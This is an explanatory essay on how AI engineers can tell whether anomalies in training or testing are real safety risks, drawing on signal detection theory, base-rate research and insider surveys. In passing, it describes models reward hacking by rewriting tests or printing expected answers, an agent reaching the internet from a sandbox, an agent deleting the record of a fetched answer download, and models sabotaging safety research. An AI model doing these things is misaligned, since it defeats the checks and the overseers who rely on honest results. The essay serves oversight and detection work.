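# How AI engineers can judge whether an anomaly in training or testing is a genuine safety risk

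## What an insider sees and what has to be judged

An anomaly is an observation in training, evaluation or internal use that the engineer did not expect and cannot yet explain. Many anomalies turn out to be bugs or flukes, but these can at first look the same as the few that are genuine safety risks. An anomaly counts here as a genuine safety risk if its cause, left alone, could lead to serious harm, whether or not the model "intended" anything.

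Technical insiders, who work at an AI developer or a testing body and see anomalies first-hand, have to judge which ones are genuine safety risks. Many risks will be visible only to people with both access to internal information and the expertise to understand it, according to *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), a press release from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports such insiders. Karl Koch, the initiative's founder, guessed in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that there are only a few thousand of them worldwide, with a wider group of outside testers and suppliers who see some of the relevant information.

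### Training, testing and agents

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Then they have the model attempt tasks, often many times each, and give each attempt a numerical score called a reward. The score may come from a human rater, a second model, or an automatic check such as running a program to see whether it works. A training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

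Developers specify how to score a model's behaviour but don't write out the behaviour itself, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the reward is the share of tests that the repaired program passes. A model can earn full marks by fixing the fault, but also by leaving it in place and rewriting the tests, or by detecting the tests and printing the answers they expect. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Sometimes a better scoring method is the only remedy needed. It is harder to judge whether the habit is confined to the training tasks that rewarded it or also appears in other work.

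Misalignment, the wider term, covers a model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not want. It describes behaviour and what drives it, and an engineer can use the term without taking a view on whether the model has wishes or awareness.

In an evaluation, engineers run the model on set tasks and record what happens, usually without changing the weights. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, while others test what it will do when a shortcut or a forbidden action is available. In red-teaming, testers search for failures by hand.

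More and more of this testing concerns agents. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends or someone stops it. Engineers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the agents' commands away from real systems. An agent can delete a file or message a stranger by mistake, whereas a chatbot only writes text that somebody still has to act on.

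### Where anomalies surface

The first sign of an anomaly is often an unexpected change in a score. A model that solved 30% of a set of problems last week might solve 70% today, though nothing in the training plan explains the jump. The model may have improved, the answers may have leaked into its training data, or the grader may have a bug, and an engineer can't tell which from the score alone.

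The transcript records what the model did in a run, including its commands, the results that came back and the final answer. A long agent run can fill hundreds of pages, and an evaluation may contain thousands of runs, so engineers read a sample of transcripts and use software, often another model, to find others worth reading. The transcript usually also includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model wrote while working. Anyone can read it, and a sentence such as "the grader only checks the last line" can show an engineer where to look. But the chain of thought is model output like any other, and it may leave out or misstate what led to an action.

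Network logs come from the machines that carry the traffic, so they do not depend on the model's own account of what it did. An engineer can learn from a log that a supposedly isolated computer contacted an outside address at 3:14 a.m., but not why it did so.

The last kind of signal is a tester's impression, after a few hundred exchanges, that something is off. This impression is not quantified and is hard to convey to a colleague. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Koch spoke, took part in OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4 and came away worried that the project was too small and too weak, and that the early safety measures did not work. Labenz had no established place to test those impressions, and so consulted friends in AI safety and then went to OpenAI's board. By Labenz's account, this led to dismissal from the programme. The episode shows someone judging how serious a problem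 was largely from direct experience of a system, and having to decide almost alone how much weight to give that judgement, though it does not establish that the worry was right.

Anomalies also arise when a company uses its own models internally, where outsiders have little chance of catching them. Koch remarked that independent evaluators basically cannot look at internal use. They can simulate it, however. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, simulates how models might behave when they assist with safety research inside a company. The institute is concerned that misaligned behaviour in that setting could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A simulation can show what a model does in the scenario its designers thought of, but only people who work at the company are in a position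 to know what happened in actual use, and even they may not know.

### Three questions inside one judgement

To judge whether an anomaly is dangerous, an engineer has to ask whether it happened as recorded, what caused it, and how much harm could follow. These questions call for different evidence, and an engineer who treats them as one can answer just one and believe that all three are settled.

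In a hypothetical case, an agent is working on a programming task in a sandbox that should have no internet connection. It scores far above earlier versions, and the network log lists a connection to a public code-hosting site.

The engineer first has to check whether the record is right. Another job on the same machine may have made the connection. The clocks on two systems may disagree, so a connection made before the run appears to have happened during it. The logging software may have cut the transcript short and left out the steps that matter. Such faults can make a harmless run look alarming, as when a log is mislabelled, or hide alarming behaviour, as when a log is missing. Koch described an unnamed frontier company whose misuse monitoring was broken for three to four weeks after a major release. The absence of alerts in those weeks would not have been evidence that there was no misuse.

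Even if the record is accurate and the agent's own command did open the connection, the cause is still unknown. A standard installation tool may have fetched a missing component, which such tools do by default. The task's instructions may have mentioned the site. Or the model may have searched for a published solution because looking up answers had earned reward in training. The log entry fits all three explanations, but what to expect next time depends on which is true. A problem caused by a faulty setting ends once someone corrects the setting, whereas a habit strengthened by training will carry over to other tasks and sandboxes.

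Harm depends on further facts, some of which have nothing to do with the model: what the agent could reach, whether it could write or only read, how many copies are running and with what permissions, and whether anyone could undo what they did. An innocent cause can carry a large risk. If a configuration mistake has connected a capable agent to real systems, people may be hurt even though the model only followed its instructions. Conversely, a model may clearly cheat on a toy puzzle that can't cause any harm, and the finding then matters for what it suggests about the same model in a hospital or a bank.

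"It was only a bug" and "it was misaligned" identify only the cause of an anomaly, so neither settles whether it is a genuine safety risk. Engineers can ask which of the three questions each method of checking helps answer, and whether it reduces false alarms, missed risks or both.

### How far insiders trust their own judgement

There is some evidence that insiders find this hard. In an anonymous survey that AIWI ran among employees of frontier AI companies, roughly half of those who answered had low confidence in their ability to judge risks. The main public account of the survey is the Cognitive Revolution interview, from shortly after the campaign's launch in July 2025. Koch paraphrased one respondent as saying that appropriate and inappropriate concerns are very hard to tell apart, and that there is a danger of turning minor issues into major crises.

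It is unclear how many people that half represents, because Koch presented the results as percentages without a head count. The figure of 170 in the interview is the number of governance researchers AIWI had consulted, not the number of people surveyed. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a June policy report that Koch co-authored, quoted from the survey, listed it as upcoming and promised a full analysis within months. AIWI appears not to have published one.

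Besides the "roughly half" who doubted their judgement, Koch reported that 55% of respondents did not know of internal whistleblowing policies that their companies say exist, over 90% could name no organisation that supports whistleblowers, and all had little or no confidence that government would understand or act on a report. If everyone answered every question, eleven people would be enough to produce these figures, since six of eleven rounds to 55% and ten of eleven is just over 90%. The true number may be far larger. But if six of eleven respondents doubted their judgement, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of doubters would run from about 23% to 83%, and that assumes a random sample.

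The survey's sample was not random, because AIWI sent dedicated links through its own network and added a public call while the survey was still running. People who answer questions about whistleblowing may be more worried than their colleagues, or may have thought harder about how uncertain they are. AIWI also has a stake in the finding, because its service *Third Opinion* exists to resolve this doubt by putting insiders' questions to outside experts anonymously. Accounts of the result differ too. Koch spoke of judging risks in general, while Labenz spoke of deciding whether specific observations are a serious cause for concern.

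A later survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, may do better. The university's ethics board approved it, and AIWI opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It tries to screen out impostors with trivial questions that only someone who works at these companies should be able to answer. In mid-2026 AIWI was still collecting responses and had promised a report.

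Even a large and careful survey of this kind would measure how confident engineers are, which may not match how well they sort anomalies. The 2025 result shows only that some insiders, perhaps many, do not feel able to make the judgement that everyone outside the company depends on them to make. To find out how well they make it, someone would have to compare their verdicts with the truth.

### Four ways a judgement can turn out

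Such a comparison has four possible results. Flagging a dangerous anomaly is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless anomaly is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct dismissal.

In an invented example, an engineer sees 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. The engineer flags 8 of the dangerous ones and 99 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
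|---|---|---|
| Engineer flags it | 8 hits | 99 false alarms |
| Engineer dismisses it | 2 misses | 891 correct dismissals |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

The engineer flags 8 of the 10 dangerous anomalies, a hit rate of 80%, and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. By most standards this engineer is capable, even though most of the flags are false alarms.

The harm from either miss depends on how serious the danger is. A flaw that someone could have corrected in testing ships with the product, or stays in a model that the company is using to build the next one.

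The 99 false alarms do less harm, but they do it sooner. Someone halts a training run while expensive hardware stands idle, or pulls colleagues off other work for a week to read transcripts. The engineer who raised the alarm also loses credibility. When presenting the survey, Koch mentioned the boy who cried wolf, a fable in which the wolf does eventually come. If an engineer's last nine warnings came to nothing, colleagues may not investigate the tenth, so false alarms can cause misses.

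False alarms are also easier to discover than misses. Colleagues investigate flags, so they generally find out when one was a false alarm. Hardly anyone rechecks the 893 anomalies that the engineer dismissed, so the two misses among them stay hidden unless harm reveals them. An engineer who learns only from feedback will therefore hear much more about being too cautious than about not being cautious enough.

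Which error deserves more tolerance depends partly on who bears the consequences. Wilson and colleagues want the law to protect any employee who reasonably believed there was a risk to public welfare, even if the employee was honestly mistaken, because the aim is to catch every potential catastrophe. That would reduce the personal consequences of raising a false alarm. It should lead to more true warnings and more mistaken ones, since it would make people more willing to speak up but no better at telling a dangerous anomaly from a harmless one.

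## Telling signal from noise: sensitivity and threshold

An engineer can become more willing to raise an alarm without getting better at judging anomalies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, gives a way to measure willingness and skill separately.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose an engineer could sum up the evidence about each anomaly in a single suspicion score. Dangerous anomalies would tend to score higher than harmless ones, but a logging bug can look sinister, and a model that has learned to cheat can leave a transcript that looks normal. A chart of how often each score occurs would show harmless and dangerous anomalies as two bell-shaped curves that overlap in the middle.

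The engineer flags every anomaly that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous anomalies but also flags more of the harmless ones. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the engineer has to make the scores of dangerous and harmless anomalies overlap less, either by getting better evidence (such as a complete network log instead of a truncated transcript) or by getting better at interpreting it.

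Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve. Nobody has to draw the curves to find it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. z(0.5) is 0, at the peak, and larger shares give larger values. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two peaks:

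c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the engineer leans towards dismissing anomalies, and a negative c means a lean towards flagging them.

The engineer in the earlier example had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Someone who only guessed would have a d′ of 0. Accuracy alone would not show the engineer's skill, because the engineer judged 899 of the 1,000 anomalies correctly, while a colleague who dismissed all of them would have been right 990 times.

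If the threshold moves but the engineer's d′ stays the same, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise and fall together along a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Better evidence moves the engineer to a higher curve.

| | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 2.12 | 42% | 1% | 5.8 | 10 |
| The engineer's threshold | 2.12 | 80% | 10% | 2 | 99 |
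| Looser threshold | 2.12 | 95% | 30% | 0.5 | 297 |
| Better evidence | 3 | 91% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 |

Engineers also use models to read transcripts, and those models have thresholds too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half the recommendations contained one planted error, which a displayed customer review always exposed. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with explanations as elaborate as a step-by-step account saying the requirements had been verified. The models caught nearly every error whatever the explanation, but their overall false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no explanation to 60% with the most elaborate one. The rate rose from 58% to 96% for a Qwen model, but by only 8 and 11 percentage points for two Claude models.

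Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts made the models more willing to reject work without reducing their sensitivity. That is hard to establish when the models miss almost nothing. The overall d′ held up (2.42 at first, 2.68 at the end) only because missed errors fell from about four in 285 to none, and the figures for Qwen imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to below 1. A test can distinguish a low threshold for raising alarms from poor sensitivity only if it includes some dangers that are hard to catch. Better evidence had a clearer benefit. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant it described, Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account dropped from 96% to 65%.

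### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common dangers are and how much each error costs. Let p be the share of anomalies that are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the anomaly is dangerous than if it is harmless. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

likelihood ratio × p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

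Rearranging gives the lowest likelihood ratio at which the engineer should flag an anomaly, known as β:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, uses a version that also includes the benefits of hits and correct dismissals.

In the example, p is 1%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 99, so to justify an alarm the evidence must be at least 99 times as probable if the anomaly is dangerous as if it is harmless. On the suspicion scale, the threshold is (ln β)/d′ + d′/2, or about 3.2 standard deviations above the harmless peak. About 87% of dangerous anomalies score below that, so even the best available policy misses them. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to 1.98, and the engineer should catch about 77% of dangerous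 anomalies at a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

The table below gives the total cost of four policies over 1,000 anomalies, with one false alarm as the unit of cost.

| Policy | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Best threshold for equal costs | 1.3 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 433 |
| Best threshold if a miss costs 50 | 7.7 | 82 | 85 | 197 |
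| The engineer's own threshold | 8 | 99 | 101 | 199 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, even the best threshold is barely better than ignoring every anomaly. The engineer's own threshold makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and it would be optimal if a miss were about 62 times as bad. Two engineers who interpret the evidence in the same way can therefore disagree about whether to flag an anomaly because they weigh the two errors differently, and rereading the transcript will not resolve that difference.

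### Rare targets

Under the formula, rarer dangers call for a stricter threshold. People do become stricter as targets grow rarer, but they may do so even when a miss would be very harmful. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (*Nature*, 2005). In a typical experiment, volunteers report whether a screen of Ls contains a T, and the researchers vary how often it does. Making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

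Radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so that half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

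Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criterion shifted towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ showed no reliable change. This suggests that people can tell targets from distractors equally well when targets are rare, but want more evidence before they report one. The true shift may be smaller for two reasons. Small studies tended to find the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

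Engineers may miss particular kinds of danger even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even if 1% of anomalies are dangerous, an engineer might see any particular kind of danger only once in several thousand anomalies.

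The shift in threshold may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help engineers more than telling them to be suspicious.

Most remedies have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms, as a looser threshold would. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports a more promising result. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, the effect was much smaller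 when the researchers asked which item looked most like the target instead of whether the target was present. An engineer could similarly pick out the most worrying transcript of the day and read it closely, though reading transcripts is very different from searching a screen.

### Categories that widen

Rarity can also make people more suspicious. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For about half the students, the share of dots from the blue end fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be. In follow-up experiments, the change persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked participants to be consistent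 and offered $10 to the five most consistent.

The same thing happened with ethical judgements in another of the experiments, in which 84 students decided whether to allow proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. If an AI company fixes its models' worst faults, its engineers might similarly start to flag oddities that they would have let pass a year earlier. The number of anomalies they judged dangerous would then stay level even though the models had improved.

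Whether people become stricter or more suspicious when targets are rare seems to depend largely on feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls, with targets present 80% or 20% of the time. The 106 participants who got feedback on every answer missed more targets when they were rare. The 98 who got none raised more false alarms when targets were rare, but did not reliably miss more. Feedback lets people see that targets are rare, while someone who keeps answering "absent" without it may suspect that they are overlooking something.

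Rarity can shift experts' thresholds too. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to spot blast cells, abnormal blood cells that often indicate leukaemia, and lowered the share of images showing them from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. People who did the feedback trials first stayed strict when blast cells became common again and the feedback stopped. An engineer who learned the job on well-behaved models might likewise be slow to adjust to one that misbehaves more often.

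Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments in which feedback that exaggerated misses made people more willing to report a target. In practice, engineers hear much more about their false alarms than about their misses, which could plausibly have the opposite effect and leave them too reluctant to report anomalies. A company could correct for this by investigating a random sample of dismissed anomalies and telling engineers what it found.

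### After many false alarms

Frequent false alarms also lead people to react to the next alarm more slowly or not at all, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care, where monitors sound constantly. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, 80% to 99% of alarms there are false or clinically insignificant.

In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded ineffectively to about 58% of alarms, for example by silencing them, ignoring them or reacting late. The paper also cites a finding by Harris and colleagues that the number of false and nuisance alarms affects how quickly staff respond. In one survey reviewed in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse quoted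 in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* recalled a colleague who noticed a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure too late because the alarm had been silenced.

These figures are stronger evidence that nurses neglect many alarms than that false alarms are the reason. A busy ward has more alarms and less time for each, and silencing a meaningless alarm is often right. A written warning from a colleague is also harder to ignore than a beep. Still, if false alarms make colleagues even partly less responsive, a looser threshold can lead them to investigate fewer dangers. Suppose they investigate 90% of the engineer's flags when the false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 60% when a looser threshold raises it to 30%. The engineer then flags 9.5 of the 10 dangers instead of 8, but colleagues investigate only 5.7 instead of 7.2. The β formula omits this effect because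 it treats the harm from each false alarm as fixed.

### How far the theory fits an engineer's work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues of risky behaviour. But d′ and c describe many judgements of similar cases, and an engineer may meet an anomaly unlike any seen before. Even the ten dangerous cases in the invented example are too few to measure d′ precisely. With 8 hits out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which puts d′ between about 1.1 and 3.2. The β formula can guide a single decision because it needs only a likelihood ratio, a base rate and the severity of each type of error, but for a new kind of anomaly all of these may be guesses.

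Laboratory observers also judge whatever the experimenter shows them, whereas engineers have to find much of their evidence themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents. Participants tested the agents' work and reviewed the results, but none of their checks could have revealed the hidden defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. Being more suspicious of the evidence they had would not have helped. They needed a different test, and they couldn't tell that from how confident they felt.

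The hardest problem is knowing which anomalies were dangerous, because hits and false alarms can't be defined without that. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. Classifying medical images is less subjective, yet the three specialists who classified the blood cells for Lyu and colleagues all agreed on only 547 of 748. It is harder still to judge whether an anomaly could lead to serious harm if left alone, since engineers who fix the cause never find out what the anomaly would have done. Two engineers who define serious harm differently will then appear to differ in skill or caution.

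A company could get around part of this problem as Evans and colleagues did, by planting cases whose answers it already knows. It could mix transcripts from models deliberately trained to misbehave with harmless oddities, slip them into engineers' ordinary work, and calculate d′ and c from the results. The planted dangers would have to be rare, because frequent ones would change the engineers' thresholds, so collecting enough of them would take a long time. The scores would apply only to dangers like those the company had thought to plant.

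## Base rates: how often an anomaly of this kind means danger

In the running example, the engineer flags 107 of 1,000 anomalies, and 8 of those 107 are dangerous. The chance that a flagged anomaly is dangerous, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 8/107, or about 7.5%. It is easy to confuse with the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous anomalies that the engineer flags (80% here). Clinicians often confuse the two when they interpret medical tests, according to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*.

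The figures are so far apart because only 1% of the anomalies are dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, an engineer with the same skill and threshold would flag 80 of them along with 90 harmless ones, and 47% of the flagged anomalies would be dangerous.

### Bayes' rule

Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds of danger are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The engineer flags 80% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, so the odds among flagged anomalies are 10 × 0.8 to 990 × 0.1, or 8 to 99. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is its likelihood ratio.

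The same step works for any evidence. Let D stand for "dangerous", H for "harmless" and E for the evidence, and let P(E | D) be the probability of the evidence if the anomaly is dangerous. The probability that an anomaly is dangerous and shows the evidence is P(D) × P(E | D). The probability that it is harmless and shows the evidence is P(H) × P(E | H). Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

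P(D | E) / P(H | E) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | H)]

In words, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With counts, the rule is simpler still:

P(D | E) = dangerous cases with the evidence / all cases with the evidence = 8 / (8 + 99)

Evidence that an anomaly is harmless adjusts the base rate in the same way. The engineer dismisses 20% of dangerous anomalies and 90% of harmless ones, so a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 (20% divided by 90%). A dismissal therefore lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.2%, or 2 in 893.

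A likelihood ratio of 8 is fairly weak evidence when dangers are rare. Suppose instead that engineers find in a network log that an agent fetched the answers to its test and then deleted the download record. If half of all dangerous anomalies look like this but only one harmless anomaly in 1,000 does, the likelihood ratio is 500, which raises a 1% chance of danger to 83%. The ratio is high mainly because harmless anomalies so rarely look this way. If one in 16 did, the ratio would be only 8.

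| Base rate | Chance of danger after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 | Chance of danger after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 83% |
| 10% | 47% | 98% |

Engineers can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both among dangerous anomalies and among harmless ones. Two such signs, each with a ratio of 8, would raise a 1% probability of danger to 39%. If both signs come from the same mislabelled log, the second adds almost nothing.

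A flag can deserve attention even if its positive predictive value is low. By the threshold formula, a 7.5% chance of danger justifies an alarm if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. But someone who mistakes the 7.5% for 80% will greatly overestimate how likely an investigation is to find real danger.

### When evidence crowds out the base rate

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told 85 people that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the first group's for every sketch. If the first group gave a sketch a 50% chance of describing an engineer, the second should have given it about 84%. The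 two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

Without a sketch, the participants used the base rates correctly, answering 30% and 70%. But when a sketch described Dick, an able, well-liked married man, and gave no clue to his profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%. They had ignored the base rate in favour of worthless evidence. An engineer could make the same mistake with a transcript in which the model writes that it needs to be careful. If harmless and dangerous runs contain such sentences equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sentence should not change the engineer's estimate of the danger.

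Distrusting the evidence may not help either. In another of the experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly student with little feeling for other people, and ranked the fields he might be studying. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, though a separate group had estimated that computer science had only about a third as many students. The psychology students expected predictions from the kind of personality tests behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time, but they relied on the sketch anyway.

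Medical training does not reliably prevent the error. NEJM's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* recounts a problem that Casscells and colleagues gave to 60 students, residents and physicians at Harvard in 1978. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? If the test catches every case, about 50 healthy people in every 1,000 will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%.

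Harvard researchers repeated the question in 2014 with a group of 61 physicians, other hospital staff and medical students. Only 14 got it right, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was 95%, given by 27 people, according to the paper as quoted in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015). Those 27 had apparently just subtracted the false positive rate from 100%.

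Another medical problem has almost the same numbers as the engineer's example. In it, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes a 1982 study by Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put that chance between 70% and 80%. If engineers make the same mistake, they will treat a flag that is probably a false alarm as a likely danger.

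In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), Bar-Hillel looked for the reason. In the report's opening problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness to a night-time accident identifies the cab as green, and in tests the witness gets either colour right 80% of the time. The prior odds of 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio of 4 give a 41% chance that the cab was green. Across three studies with a total of 147 people, both the median answer and the most common one were 80%.

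Changing the order of the facts or the majority colour made no difference. Bar-Hillel concluded that people leave out base rates because they think them irrelevant. To them, the mix of cabs in the city seems to have nothing to do with this particular cab. In a version with the same numbers, one of two motors had caused 85% of a pumping station's breakdowns, and an imperfect device pointed to the other. Here the base rate seemed to describe the motors themselves, and the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. But the effect was unreliable, with medians ranging from 38% to 75% across five versions of this kind.

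An engineer may dismiss a finding that 1% of anomalies are dangerous because it seems to be about other anomalies, whereas a record of reward hacking in 30 of a particular training task's last 40 runs sounds like a fact about the case at hand. Both figures are base rates, and they are used in the same way in Bayes' rule.

### Counting cases

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that much of the difficulty comes from stating the problem in percentages. With percentages, a person has to multiply the base rate by the hit rate, multiply the remainder by the false-alarm rate, and divide the first product by the sum of the two. With counts, a person only has to add the true and false positives and divide the true positives by the total. If 8 of 10 women with cancer test positive and so do 95 of 990 women without it, then 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

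They tested this on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Across 15 problems, including the mammogram and cab problems, the students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with counts. Versions that left out a step of the calculation raised these figures to 28% and 50%. Counts also help experts. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians working from percentages are right in only about 10% of cases. In a study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe, physicians given counts were right 46% of the time.

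Later work found a smaller benefit. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs put the average success rate at 4% with percentages and 24% with counts. An earlier conference version, McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, drew on 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Counts helped less when the percentage and count problems both came with a diagram or both omitted a step. Weber and colleagues found that many people who fail with counts turn them back into percentages and struggle with the harder calculation. It may be better to do the calculation for engineers, for instance by showing beside each new alert that 8 of the last 107 like it were real.

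Counts are useful only if they come from cases as they naturally occur. Suppose a company tests the engineer on 50 dangerous transcripts and 50 harmless ones. At the usual hit rate and false-alarm rate, the engineer flags 40 of the dangerous ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so 89% of the flags are right. In ordinary work, only 7.5% of the same engineer's flags are right, because about 1% of transcripts are dangerous, not the 50% the company chose for the test.

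### How general the neglect is

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the idea that people routinely ignore base rates. Koehler read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience. Even Kahneman and Tversky's two groups differed by five points, a small but statistically significant difference. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, reran the engineer and lawyer problem and found that people gave base rates more weight when they watched the sketches being picked at random than when they were only told about it.

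Koehler also objected that few real tasks are as tidy as these experiments, in which someone gives the participant a base rate and vouches for it. A reply in the same journal, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. The two positions are fairly close. People can use base rates, and how much they do so depends heavily on how they learn them.

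Engineers mostly learn base rates from experience, so if Koehler is right, they probably give them some weight. But their experience is skewed because they seldom hear about the dangers they missed. In the earlier example, an engineer with the stricter threshold catches about 4 of the 10 dangers. If that engineer counted only confirmed cases, they would conclude that 0.4% of anomalies are dangerous instead of 1%. This underestimate would seem to justify an even stricter threshold, which would lead to more misses.

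### Which base rate an AI engineer could use

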